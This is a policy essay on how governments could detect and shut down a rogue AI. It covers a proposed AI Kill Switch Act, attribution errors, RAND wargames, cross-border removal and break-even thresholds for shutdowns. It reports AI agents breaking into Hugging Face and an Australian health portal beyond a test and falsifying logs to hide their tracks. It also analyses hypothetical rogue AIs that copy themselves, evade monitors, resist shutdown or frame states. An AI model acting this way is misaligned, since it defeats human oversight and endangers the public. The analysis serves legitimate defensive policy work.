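The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would deal with shutdowns in cases where a developer still controls its model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the US House on July 23, 2026. The official record of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9917 and shows only its introduction, so it does not yet bind any company.

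The bill would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users and shut the system down.

The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitors, pursuit of a goal that people did not intend, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. This definition is much broader than the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*. But the order would have to be proportionate to the incident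 and could start with limits on access or speed. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order, and the government would get no direct access to its servers.

The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and notify users where possible. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. If a company earned $50 billion a year from its models, or about $137 million a day, the fine alone might cost it less than stopping.

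The provisions on dependent services are weaker. When writing rules on shutdown capability, the secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But the US House of Representatives text does not require a working backup before an emergency order, and companies would notify users only after receiving the order. A hospital might therefore learn that it needed a substitute only when its AI service was about to stop.

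The bill might not have applied to the incident its sponsors cite. It excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, although their actions extended far beyond it. An unreleased model also caused most of the trouble, while the bill covers companies that make the technology available to others. Lawmakers could extend the bill to internal use and any test that affects outside systems.

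A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would let the companies decide whether to activate a switch. Kennedy tried to speed its passage in September 2026, but Rand Paul objected, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Paul worried that an open-ended requirement might cover tools such as software that analyzes drug prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds would exclude many small developers, but a small medical product built on a large company's model could still stop working if that model were shut down.

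### Copies beyond the reach of an order

An order to a developer cannot stop copies of a model on machines the developer does not control, and neither can OpenAI's Control Room. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that advanced models might copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also keep using it after the developer closes its service.

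Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal off switch is nearly impossible because people use so many different models and agents. He recommends that organizations control their own agents and block outside ones. That would limit the damage at each organization, but nobody would be responsible for removing a copy of the rogue AI from an abandoned server.

A shutdown order could still help in the first hours, before a model has copied itself elsewhere. It could also weaken a rogue AI later if its agents depended on the developer's servers for harder reasoning. If independent copies already existed, they would keep running while the developer's customers lost service. Officials would therefore need evidence of where the rogue AI runs before ordering a full shutdown. If that evidence was uncertain, they could suspend the suspicious accounts first and keep the model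 available to hospitals and the defenders.

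## Hitting the wrong target and alarming other states

Before officials can look for the machines a rogue AI occupies, they have to establish that there is one. Attribution can go wrong in three ways:

- Defenders may take an ordinary failure, such as a faulty update, for an attack by an AI. They would then cut people off from services to stop an opponent that does not exist.
- They may confuse a rogue AI with a foreign state. Blaming a state for what an AI did could start a war, and blaming an AI for what a state did could lead defenders to share their plans with the attacker.
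- They may take an innocent AI system or network for the rogue AI and damage it while the real one keeps spreading.

Correct attribution may not prevent a conflict either. If defenders pursue a rogue AI onto another country's servers, that country's government may know nothing about the AI and see only an intrusion.

### The November 2026 outages

A series of outages in the United States in November 2026 showed how readily people now suspect AI when systems fail. Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide for nearly 24 hours on Thursday, November 12. The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for almost five hours. The following Monday a failure at the bank JPMorgan Chase disrupted payments and online banking for hours. A separate failure at United Airlines delayed about 150 flights, according to The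 Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026).

That Monday evening the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI." SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Mullin was passing on the theory of a technology expert he would not name, who thought that programs able to write and repair their own code might be overwhelming older systems. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) noted that Mullin offered no technical evidence. In the same interview he said he was 98% certain that this was not a cyberattack and called the incidents unrelated. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted these qualifications, but its headline left them out and presented a second-hand theory as an official admission.

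Microsoft blamed a bug it had introduced in July, along with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, and ruled out AI agents as a cause. Chase blamed a software bug, which an FBI official traced to a release earlier the same day, according to Lichtenberg.

Investigators have learned the most about the FAA's failure. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the agency's communications network, was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. He did not know that the fiber-optic line he was connecting had a fault. According to FAA chief Bryan Bedford, the technician forced the installation through, which flooded the network with signals (FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* covers Bedford's December 1 testimony to Congress). Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude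 traffic.

The companies still disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris attributes the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). Cisco, which made one type, says the two work together when properly integrated, and the maker of the other says its device performed as the contractor had configured it. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports both replies and mentions an inspector general's investigation. The FAA's analysis is preliminary, but none of the parties blames an AI system.

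On November 18 the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Herbert Lin of Stanford University considered a common cause very unlikely but said he could not rule it out. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable".

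Whether Marlin is right depends on how common such outages are. If they occur independently at an average of one a week, a week with six or more should come about once in 30 years. At an average of two a week, it should come about once every 14 months. The outages could also share an innocent cause. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI tools now find so many software flaws that organizations install fixes too quickly, according to Business Standard's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. This may explain the National Security Agency's trouble with a classified network on November 17, which Clayton linked to patching. It explains the FAA's router and Microsoft's July bug less well.

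If Warner's explanation is even partly correct, a defensive campaign would produce its own false alarms. Defenders would press thousands of organizations to patch their systems at once, some of those systems would fail, and the failures could look like the rogue AI's work.

The FAA case also shows how long an explanation can take. An employee helped find the faulty site within hours, but four days later the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, still said he had no clarity about the root cause. Bedford presented the preliminary findings 18 days after the failure. Anyone who wanted to cut networks on the first evening could have argued that nobody had yet ruled out an AI attack.

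### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The RAND exercises on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents suggest how officials might act during such a period of uncertainty. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, with four groups over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. The 50 participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, 11 of them in the last group, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

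In the first of two turns, the players faced a cyberattack that had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

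In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. The last column below is an inference about what each response would do if the suspicion were wrong.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | Possible result of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait | A rogue AI spreads while the two countries prepare to fight each other |
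| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China | The coalition looks for people when it should be isolating machines |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks | If China was the attacker, it learns how the United States defends itself |

The players thought the United States could not both mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation. When they did not know whether more attacks would follow, they leaned toward more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

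They also looked for "no-regret" options, steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Better defenses and plans fit the description well, but isolating a data center does not, because its customers lose service and the defenders will have good reason to regret that if the cause turns out to be a faulty update.

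All four groups doubted that the government could shut down vehicles, robots and industrial systems on a large scale. The players expected to need help from the companies, some of them abroad, that make and run the machines, and some players wanted physical off switches in case the software was compromised. The players also did not know which systems were most at risk or which infrastructure to unplug first. Without that knowledge, officials might choose a broad shutdown because they could not identify a narrower one.

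The exercise has limits. Each session lasted two hours, and the players needed no preparation. Nobody played China, so the sessions could not show how its government would have interpreted an American move. The organizers also revealed the true attacker after one turn, whereas a real government might spend weeks acting on a wrong belief about who was responsible. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between sessions and do not report how many players supported each option. Their results are good evidence that attribution would dominate the discussion, but a poor guide to what a president would decide.

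### Innocent AI systems and networks

A rogue AI may be a copy of a model that thousands of organizations use lawfully. A scan for the model's files would find the lawful copies as well as the rogue ones, and only their behavior would distinguish them. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had run on GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face's staff used to analyze the attack, a program that deleted every copy it found would have deleted the staff's copy too.

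Defenders can misidentify an attacker because attackers often work through other people's computers. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian hacking group, had taken over servers and tools belonging to Iranian hackers and used them against its own targets. A victim who struck back at the apparent source would have hit the Iranians instead of Turla. A rogue AI could be even harder to trace if it operated from hundreds of ordinary companies' machines at once.

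Members of the public might make similar mistakes, because a person looking at a delivery robot usually can't tell whether a rogue AI controls it. In two of the RAND sessions, the players discussed what to ask of civilians. Some thought people might have to destroy machines that could be dangerous, while others objected that this could wreck equipment needed for the response.

Defenders can reduce these errors by asking the owner of a suspicious system what the system is doing before they disable it. If the owner does not answer, defenders can block the system's connections first, which is easier to undo than deleting it.

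### A rogue AI that plants evidence

A rogue AI might also cause an attribution error deliberately. It could attack from servers in China and leave Chinese-language comments in its code so that the United States would blame China. The RAND results suggest this could help the AI, since players who suspected China favored a response that ruled out the cooperation they wanted against a rogue AI. It could also leave false traces of itself in hospitals or data centers so that defenders would shut them down. Leaving these traces would take very little effort, and each closure would harm the people who depend on the site.

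No one has reported an AI system framing someone else to provoke a strike, so this scenario is hypothetical, but AI systems already have some of the skills it requires. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation*. But framing someone else is harder than hiding one's own actions, because a false trail has to match what investigators already know about the supposed culprit.

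Human hackers have been disguising their attacks as the work of others for a while. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computers during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of it resembled the work of North Korean hackers, and analysts at first disagreed about who had made it. About a month later, the security company Kaspersky showed that the makers had forged a piece of data inside the program to match North Korean malware. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The deception eventually failed, but in a crisis, officials who expect another attack within days might retaliate before a month has passed.

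A rogue AI would also have reasons not to try. A war between two large countries could destroy the data centers and power plants it runs on, and a forgery that investigators exposed would unite those countries against it. The plan makes more sense for an AI that is about to lose anyway, or one that needs only a few weeks of confusion.

A state could also exploit this confusion by attacking a rival and then claiming that one of its own AI systems had escaped. The rival would find this hard to disprove, especially now that AI agents have broken into other people's systems during tests. Defenders who accepted every such claim would give states an easy excuse for attacks, but a country that had really lost control of an AI would have less reason to ask for help if it didn't expect to be believed.

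### Removing a rogue AI from another country's servers

Suppose American defenders find a copy of a rogue AI on a server in China. To remove it themselves, they have to break in and gain control of the machine, as spies and saboteurs do, and then delete files. Ben Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, argued that states often enter foreign networks to protect themselves, but that the other side cannot easily tell such an intrusion from preparations for an attack. A hunter-killer AI would make this problem worse because it would enter many systems quickly and keep its access for as long as it needed.

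International law gives the defenders only a narrow justification. The rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001 allow a state to respond to another state's unlawful act with countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal. But a government whose companies unknowingly host a rogue AI may have done nothing unlawful. The defenders could instead plead necessity, but they would have to show that breaking in was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and that it did not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. Deleting software from a foreign hospital's servers might fail the second condition.

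AI agents have already accessed systems in other countries without permission. Australia's government said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals, according to VOA. Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI had by then acknowledged other incidents. If the portal had belonged to a rival of the United States, and no company had come forward, that country's officials might reasonably have suspected American intelligence.

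The removal of the PlugX malware offers a better model. Infected computers in many countries contacted a server run by Sekoia.io. The company asked each country's authorities to decide whether to clean the machines on their territory, rather than cleaning them all on its own initiative, and called this procedure "sovereign disinfection". It took months, which was acceptable for old malware that nobody was actively using against the police. A spreading rogue AI would leave far less time.

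Defenders who cannot wait can block traffic between the infected servers and their own country without entering the servers. The rogue AI would keep running abroad and might find other routes, but the foreign government would have much less reason to think it was under attack.

### A nuclear explosion in space

The most serious misunderstanding could come from Vermeer's last resort, an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, which is viable only if other nuclear powers do not retaliate. Their early-warning satellites can detect a missile launch but cannot show whether the warhead will explode in space or over a city. Military planners have long considered a high-altitude explosion a likely opening move in a nuclear war because it could disable an opponent's communications before the main attack. The many explosions needed would look like a first strike even to a government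 that knew about the rogue AI.

Such explosions would also harm other countries directly. The American test over the Pacific in July 1962 disabled several satellites, including Britain's first. Damage to early-warning satellites would be particularly dangerous, because a government that suddenly could not detect missile launches might assume that someone had disabled its satellites on purpose.

A false alarm in 1995 shows how little it can take to alarm a nuclear-armed state. On January 25, scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket came down harmlessly. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Historians disagree about how close Russia came to retaliating.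 The incident involved a single unarmed rocket and no nuclear explosion, and it happened during a period of good relations.

The United States could tell Russia and China in advance what it was about to do, but a state planning a surprise attack could send the same message. Some of the RAND players still listed electromagnetic pulse weapons among the ways to strike back at the rogue AI, so the idea might come up in a real crisis.

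### Mutual sabotage as deterrence

States may soon have another reason to treat any unexplained intrusion at a data center as an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on model training and go as far as bombing data centers. This threat would deter states from seeking such dominance. Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that states are already in roughly this position and should make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centers away from cities.

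Rivals might also act because they feared that the project would escape control. MAIM therefore overlaps with a defensive campaign, and those targeted could easily confuse the two. If American agents entered a Chinese data center to delete a rogue AI, the staff would find damaged files and a stopped training run, just as they would after sabotage. A state that sabotaged a rival could claim afterwards that it had been hunting a rogue AI. An ordinary hardware fault might also look like sabotage.

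Critics have mostly questioned whether states could know enough to make the threats work. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that progress toward very advanced AI is much harder to observe from outside than the proposal assumes. A state might then strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Other critics doubt that a government would risk war over a rival's training run, or that sabotage would delay the rival for long.

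Supporters can reply that sabotage may happen whether or not anyone names it, and that agreed limits would make it less dangerous. Those limits would also help a defensive campaign if they included a way to announce one. Without an announcement, a campaign that enters foreign data centers is more dangerous when states already expect sabotage, however good its reason.

### Shared evidence, notice and agreed procedures

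Attribution often requires information that no single organization has. In the July 2026 incident, Hugging Face had the attackers' logs and OpenAI had the records of its own tests, and neither saw the connection until they talked. Governments would have to make such contacts faster. The RAND players wanted the ability to analyze AI attacks quickly and noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies. Those companies may have reasons to blame someone else, as the argument over the FAA's routers shows.

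Evidence shared between states is most convincing when the recipient can check it. A list of infected servers and a description of what to look for would let Chinese engineers examine their own machines, whereas with only a summary of American conclusions they would have to trust a rival. Sharing the list is also risky, because it could reveal how the Americans found the servers, and a dishonest recipient could use it to capture the rogue AI and study it.

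Officials can also test their own conclusions. After the November outages, Senator Chuck Schumer called for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the assumption that nothing unusual had happened, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). A standing team like this would be just as useful for challenging claims that a rogue AI or a foreign state was responsible.

Advance notice also helps people recognize a planned action when they see it. After the outages, Mullin suggested that companies warn their customers before installing large patches. If companies also had to tell a national response center, its staff could quickly check whether a failing system was under maintenance. Notice to foreign governments has to reach the people who watch networks and radar screens, and Norway's notice did not. Notice may also warn the rogue AI if the AI can read the messages, so governments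 would need a separate channel and might give only a few minutes' notice.

With agreed procedures, states could avoid entering each other's systems. The country hosting a server would isolate it within a fixed time of a request, and the requesting country would send evidence and, if asked, technical help. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, already requires its members to staff a contact point around the clock for urgent requests, but neither China nor Russia has joined it. Rivals would also have to settle what happens if the host country refuses or does not reply, and they are least likely to agree on this point.

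### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The idea was several years old. At a 2023 summit in California, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorized talks, and delegations met in Switzerland the next year. The Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, according to attendees interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

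The White House announced the channel on September 25, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. The American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the announcement gave no starting date and that the two countries had not defined which incidents would justify a message or what information each would share.

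Progress since then has been slow. In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On November 12, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described it as a proposal under development. Neither government is known to have announced that the channel is working.

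Later that month, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would seem to rule out a defensive AI that decides by itself to attack foreign servers, if both governments count such an attack as a major military operation. But the agreement is not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts warn of wider risks*.

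A working channel would be most useful when one country knows that an AI has escaped and the other can see only an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a government would probably send a message if an AI agent gained unauthorized access to systems in either country. He added that both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, since a government can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, no government could have explained what happened until OpenAI realized, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were responsible.

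The other government also has to answer the call and believe what it hears. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A rogue AI might also forge messages or block the line. The RAND players wanted communications that the AI could not have compromised, and a back channel to China that both sides had used before any crisis. Regular drills would partly meet that need. The two governments could start with harmless cases, such as reporting a test agent that strayed onto a server in the other country, and learn how long a message takes to reach someone who can act on it.

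## When an aggressive defense is worth its damage

Better attribution would make officials more certain that a rogue AI exists, but they would still have to choose a response before they knew for sure. Waiting may let the AI do more harm, while acting on a false alarm would needlessly cut people off from hospitals and payments. One way to decide how sure officials must be before acting is to compare the expected losses from acting and from waiting.

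### A break-even probability

The comparison needs six quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the threat is real.
- *L* is the harm the rogue AI would do if defenders did not take the measure.
- *e* is the share of that harm the measure would prevent.
- *C* is the measure's own cost, including collateral damage.
- *S* is the loss from a secondary disaster, such as a defensive AI that escapes control or a war with a state that misreads the measure.
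- *r* is the probability that the measure causes such a disaster.

Acting is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it can be expected to cost:

*p e L* > *C* + *r S*

The break-even probability is therefore (*C* + *r S*) / (*e L*). The two cases below use invented figures in billions of dollars, with *L* at 500 and *S* at 400.

| | Broad shutdown | Targeted isolation |
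|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented if the threat is real (*e L*) | 0.4 × 500 = 200 | 0.2 × 500 = 100 |
| The measure's own cost (*C*) | 50 | 1 |
| Expected loss from a secondary disaster (*r S*) | 0.05 × 400 = 20 | 0.01 × 400 = 4 |
| Break-even probability | 70 / 200 = 0.35 | 5 / 100 = 0.05 |

Isolating a few sites is better than doing nothing once defenders are more than 5% sure, and a broad shutdown is better than doing nothing above 35%. But isolation remains the better of the two up to 65%, even though it prevents only half as much harm. If *p* is how sure the defenders are, the shutdown's expected net benefit is 200*p* − 70 and isolation's is 100*p* − 5, so the shutdown is better only when *p* is above 0.65.

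Gruetzemacher's threshold leaves out some of these quantities. He considers a measure appropriate once the incident's damage is of the same order of magnitude as the measure's own. This works best if the threat is certain and the measure stops nearly all of the harm. If the broad shutdown prevents 40% of the harm and the threat is 50% likely, *L* has to exceed $350 billion, seven times the shutdown's own cost, to justify it. He also applies the threshold to damage that has already happened, but a shutdown can prevent only future damage, so past damage matters mainly as evidence of how much more to expect.

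A similar calculation can be used to decide whether to release a new model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a threshold from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad should hold the model back unless the chance that it is unsafe is below about 1%. From even odds, reaching that threshold takes at least 915 tests without a failure if the harm occurs at a rate of one in 100, and 92,097 if the rate is one in 10,000. A developer may have weeks to run these tests, but officials in an emergency have to estimate *p* from logs and incomplete reports of a single incident.

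### How much harm a rogue AI could do

The most prominent figure for *L* comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his September 12, 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to rise if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards.

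Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* that Amodei was arguing for slower AI development, not for network shutdowns. He extrapolated from the Hugging Face incident. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he acknowledged that the incident had done minimal economic damage but thought that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic.

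Security experts disagree about the estimate. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Amodei gave few specifics and that the agents at Hugging Face had been running without their safety classifiers. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says an ordinary botnet runs almost for free on the devices it hijacks, while AI agents need models and computing power. The provider of a commercial model can cut the agents off, and someone has to pay for the computing to run a freely downloadable one.

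Lee was describing human attackers. A rogue AI might steal its computing power, although it would still have to find machines that could run it. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, since they would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers. A swarm could therefore be extremely costly without coming close to taking over the internet.

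Smaller incidents are also plausible. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites earlier RAND scenarios in which an AI incident costs anywhere from millions of dollars to billions or more. Those scenarios draw on comparisons with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The break-even probabilities below show how much the choice of *L* matters if everything else in the two cases stays the same.

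| Harm if defenders do nothing (*L*) | Broad shutdown | Targeted isolation |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| $100 billion | Never worthwhile | 25% |
| $300 billion | 58% | 8% |
| $500 billion | 35% | 5% |
| $900 billion | 19% | 3% |

Amodei's estimate of "hundreds of billions" covers the last three rows, so someone who accepts it could still reasonably demand anything from 19% to 58% certainty before a broad shutdown. For an incident on the scale of NotPetya, which did about $10 billion in damage, neither measure would be worth its cost even if the threat were certain.

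### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a real incident begins on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. An alarm detects 99% of these incidents and goes off by mistake on 0.1% of all other days. In a million days, it would go off on 99 of the 100 days with a real incident and on about 1,000 of the days without one. The chance that any given alarm is right is therefore

99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

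When attacks are rare, an alarm that goes off falsely on only one ordinary day in a thousand can still give about ten false alarms for each real one. People often overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that it made intrusions into computer networks hard to detect. Erbacher (2022) argued in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that his field still did not clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

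*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a program for detecting malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected. They preferred to have human analysts sort through these rather than tune the program to raise fewer alarms and risk missing real attacks. This choice is sensible when a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check, but it would be disastrous if each alarm shut down a region's data centers.

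In the invented cases, a 9% chance that an alarm is real is enough to justify targeted isolation but not a broad shutdown. Isolating sites after every alarm has an expected benefit of $9 billion and an expected cost of $5 billion. An automatic broad shutdown has an expected benefit of $18 billion and an expected cost of $70 billion, an average loss of $52 billion per alarm. It would break even only if the false-alarm rate fell from one ordinary day in 1,000 to about one in 5,400.

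A second check could raise the probability much faster. If it confirms 99% of real incidents and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, an alarm that passes both checks has about a 66% chance of being right. But the two checks have to be independent. If both rely on the same logs, and a faulty update has corrupted them, the second check adds almost no information.

The 9% figure also depends on how often real incidents occur, which nobody knows. If one began every 1,000 days instead of every 10,000, the same alarm would be right about half the times it went off. An automatic response that is reckless today might become reasonable if rogue AI incidents became common, so defenders would need to revise their thresholds as they learned more.

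Security software can take its own uncertainty into account. *Agentic SABRE* (2026) describes a ransomware defense that acts by itself only if it rates the risk as very high and its own uncertainty as low. When it is too uncertain, it passes the case to a person. A similar rule would suit a defensive AI that can isolate machines. But the risk would be harder to estimate than with ransomware, which has a long history, because there has never been a catastrophic loss of control. A rogue AI could also behave unusually on purpose to keep the defender uncertain and delay an automatic response.

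### The case for early action

A rogue AI is probably easiest to stop soon after it escapes. Gruetzemacher classifies such systems by capability and by how deeply they have entrenched themselves in infrastructure. He calls the short period when a very capable system is operating independently but has not yet set up copies or backups elsewhere the "self-exfiltration window". During this period, the system still depends on computers and networks that defenders can identify. Once entrenched, it may control money or physical assets and have prepared for defenders' likely measures.

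In the rule, entrenchment lowers *e* and raises *C*. Isolating one data center might stop the AI on the first day, while a week later the only effective measure might be a shutdown that does 50 times as much damage. Defenders could also act too late because they mistake a much more dangerous system for what Gruetzemacher calls a "nuisance rogue", a system that resists shutdown but lacks the skill or access to be hard to contain. The two might look the same in the first hours.

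An emergency can become harder to handle long before anyone notices an escape. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets out requirements that become more severe as the situation worsens. An organization should never depend on an AI system in ways that prevent a safe shutdown. If it already does, it has to restore its ability to shut the system down before letting it continue with actions that affect safety. If it doesn't do this in time and losses follow, it may have to cut the system's network access or terminate the infrastructure the system runs on.

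Waiting has value too, because defenders may learn whether the threat is real. Suppose the threat is 40% likely. A broad shutdown today has an expected net benefit of 0.4 × 200 − 70 = $10 billion. If defenders investigate for a day, learn the truth and shut down only if the threat is real, they avoid paying for a false alarm. Even if the rogue AI's progress in that time cuts *e* from 0.4 to 0.3, the expected net benefit is

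0.4 × (0.3 × 500 − 70) = $32 billion.

Waiting remains better unless the delay brings *e* below 0.19. But at a probability of 80%, the defenders should act immediately if a day's delay would bring *e* below about 0.37. The case for early action is strongest when the threat is already likely, the AI is entrenching itself quickly, or an investigation would reveal little.

### The case for restraint

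Some harm is permanent. Defenders can reconnect a network, but they cannot revive a patient who died because an emergency call failed. Whether they can undo a measure also affects how sure they need to be, because a false alarm costs less if they can end the measure once they recognize the mistake. Suppose the broad shutdown costs $10 billion a day and lasts five days in a real incident, but defenders can identify a false alarm and restore service after one day. The break-even condition becomes

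200*p* = 20 + 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*),

which gives a probability of about 19% instead of 35%. A measure that destroys equipment has no such advantage, since it costs as much in a false alarm as in a real incident.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering in which a control action can be unsafe if operators omit it when it is needed, take it when it isn't, take it at the wrong time, or keep it in place for too long or too short a time. Defenders debating whether to shut down a network can easily overlook how long to keep it down, so they should agree before they begin on what evidence would lead them to end the shutdown.

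An aggressive measure may also leave people less able to respond, as Vermeer worries a nuclear pulse could. Suppose a shutdown has a 70% chance of halving the harm and a 30% chance of failing and increasing the harm by 30%, because people can no longer coordinate. On average it prevents only 26% of the harm (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.3), and the break-even probability in the first case rises from 35% to 54%.

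When a measure's effect is uncertain, multiplying an average *e* by an average *L* can overstate the harm it prevents, because the most dangerous rogue AI is probably also the hardest to stop. Suppose defenders are equally likely to face either of two systems. A highly capable one would do $900 billion in damage, of which a shutdown would prevent 10%, or $90 billion. A weaker one would do $100 billion, of which a shutdown would prevent 70%, or $70 billion. The shutdown would therefore prevent $80 billion of harm on average, but multiplying the averages, which are again $500 billion and 40%, gives $200 billion. To justify the shutdown, defenders would have to be about 88% sure of the threat, rather than 35%.

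The case for early action applies best to narrow measures that defenders can reverse, while the case for restraint applies best to broad or permanent ones, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Vermeer likewise prefers cutting power to a region or a group of data centers over a nuclear pulse whenever defenders can identify the targets. The choice is hard when a capable AI is about to leave a known data center and only a wide network cut could stop it. Defenders might then have to accept a substantial risk of being wrong, but they could limit the damage from a mistake by making the first cut short and extending it only if the evidence grew stronger.

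### When the harm is human extinction

Evan Hubinger, known for his AI safety work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. His figure covers every way this could happen and is not the chance that a particular alarm is real. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is a chance of roughly 1 in 35,000 each day. At that rate, if an extinction threat began on an identifiable day, the alarm described earlier would be right about 3% of the time.

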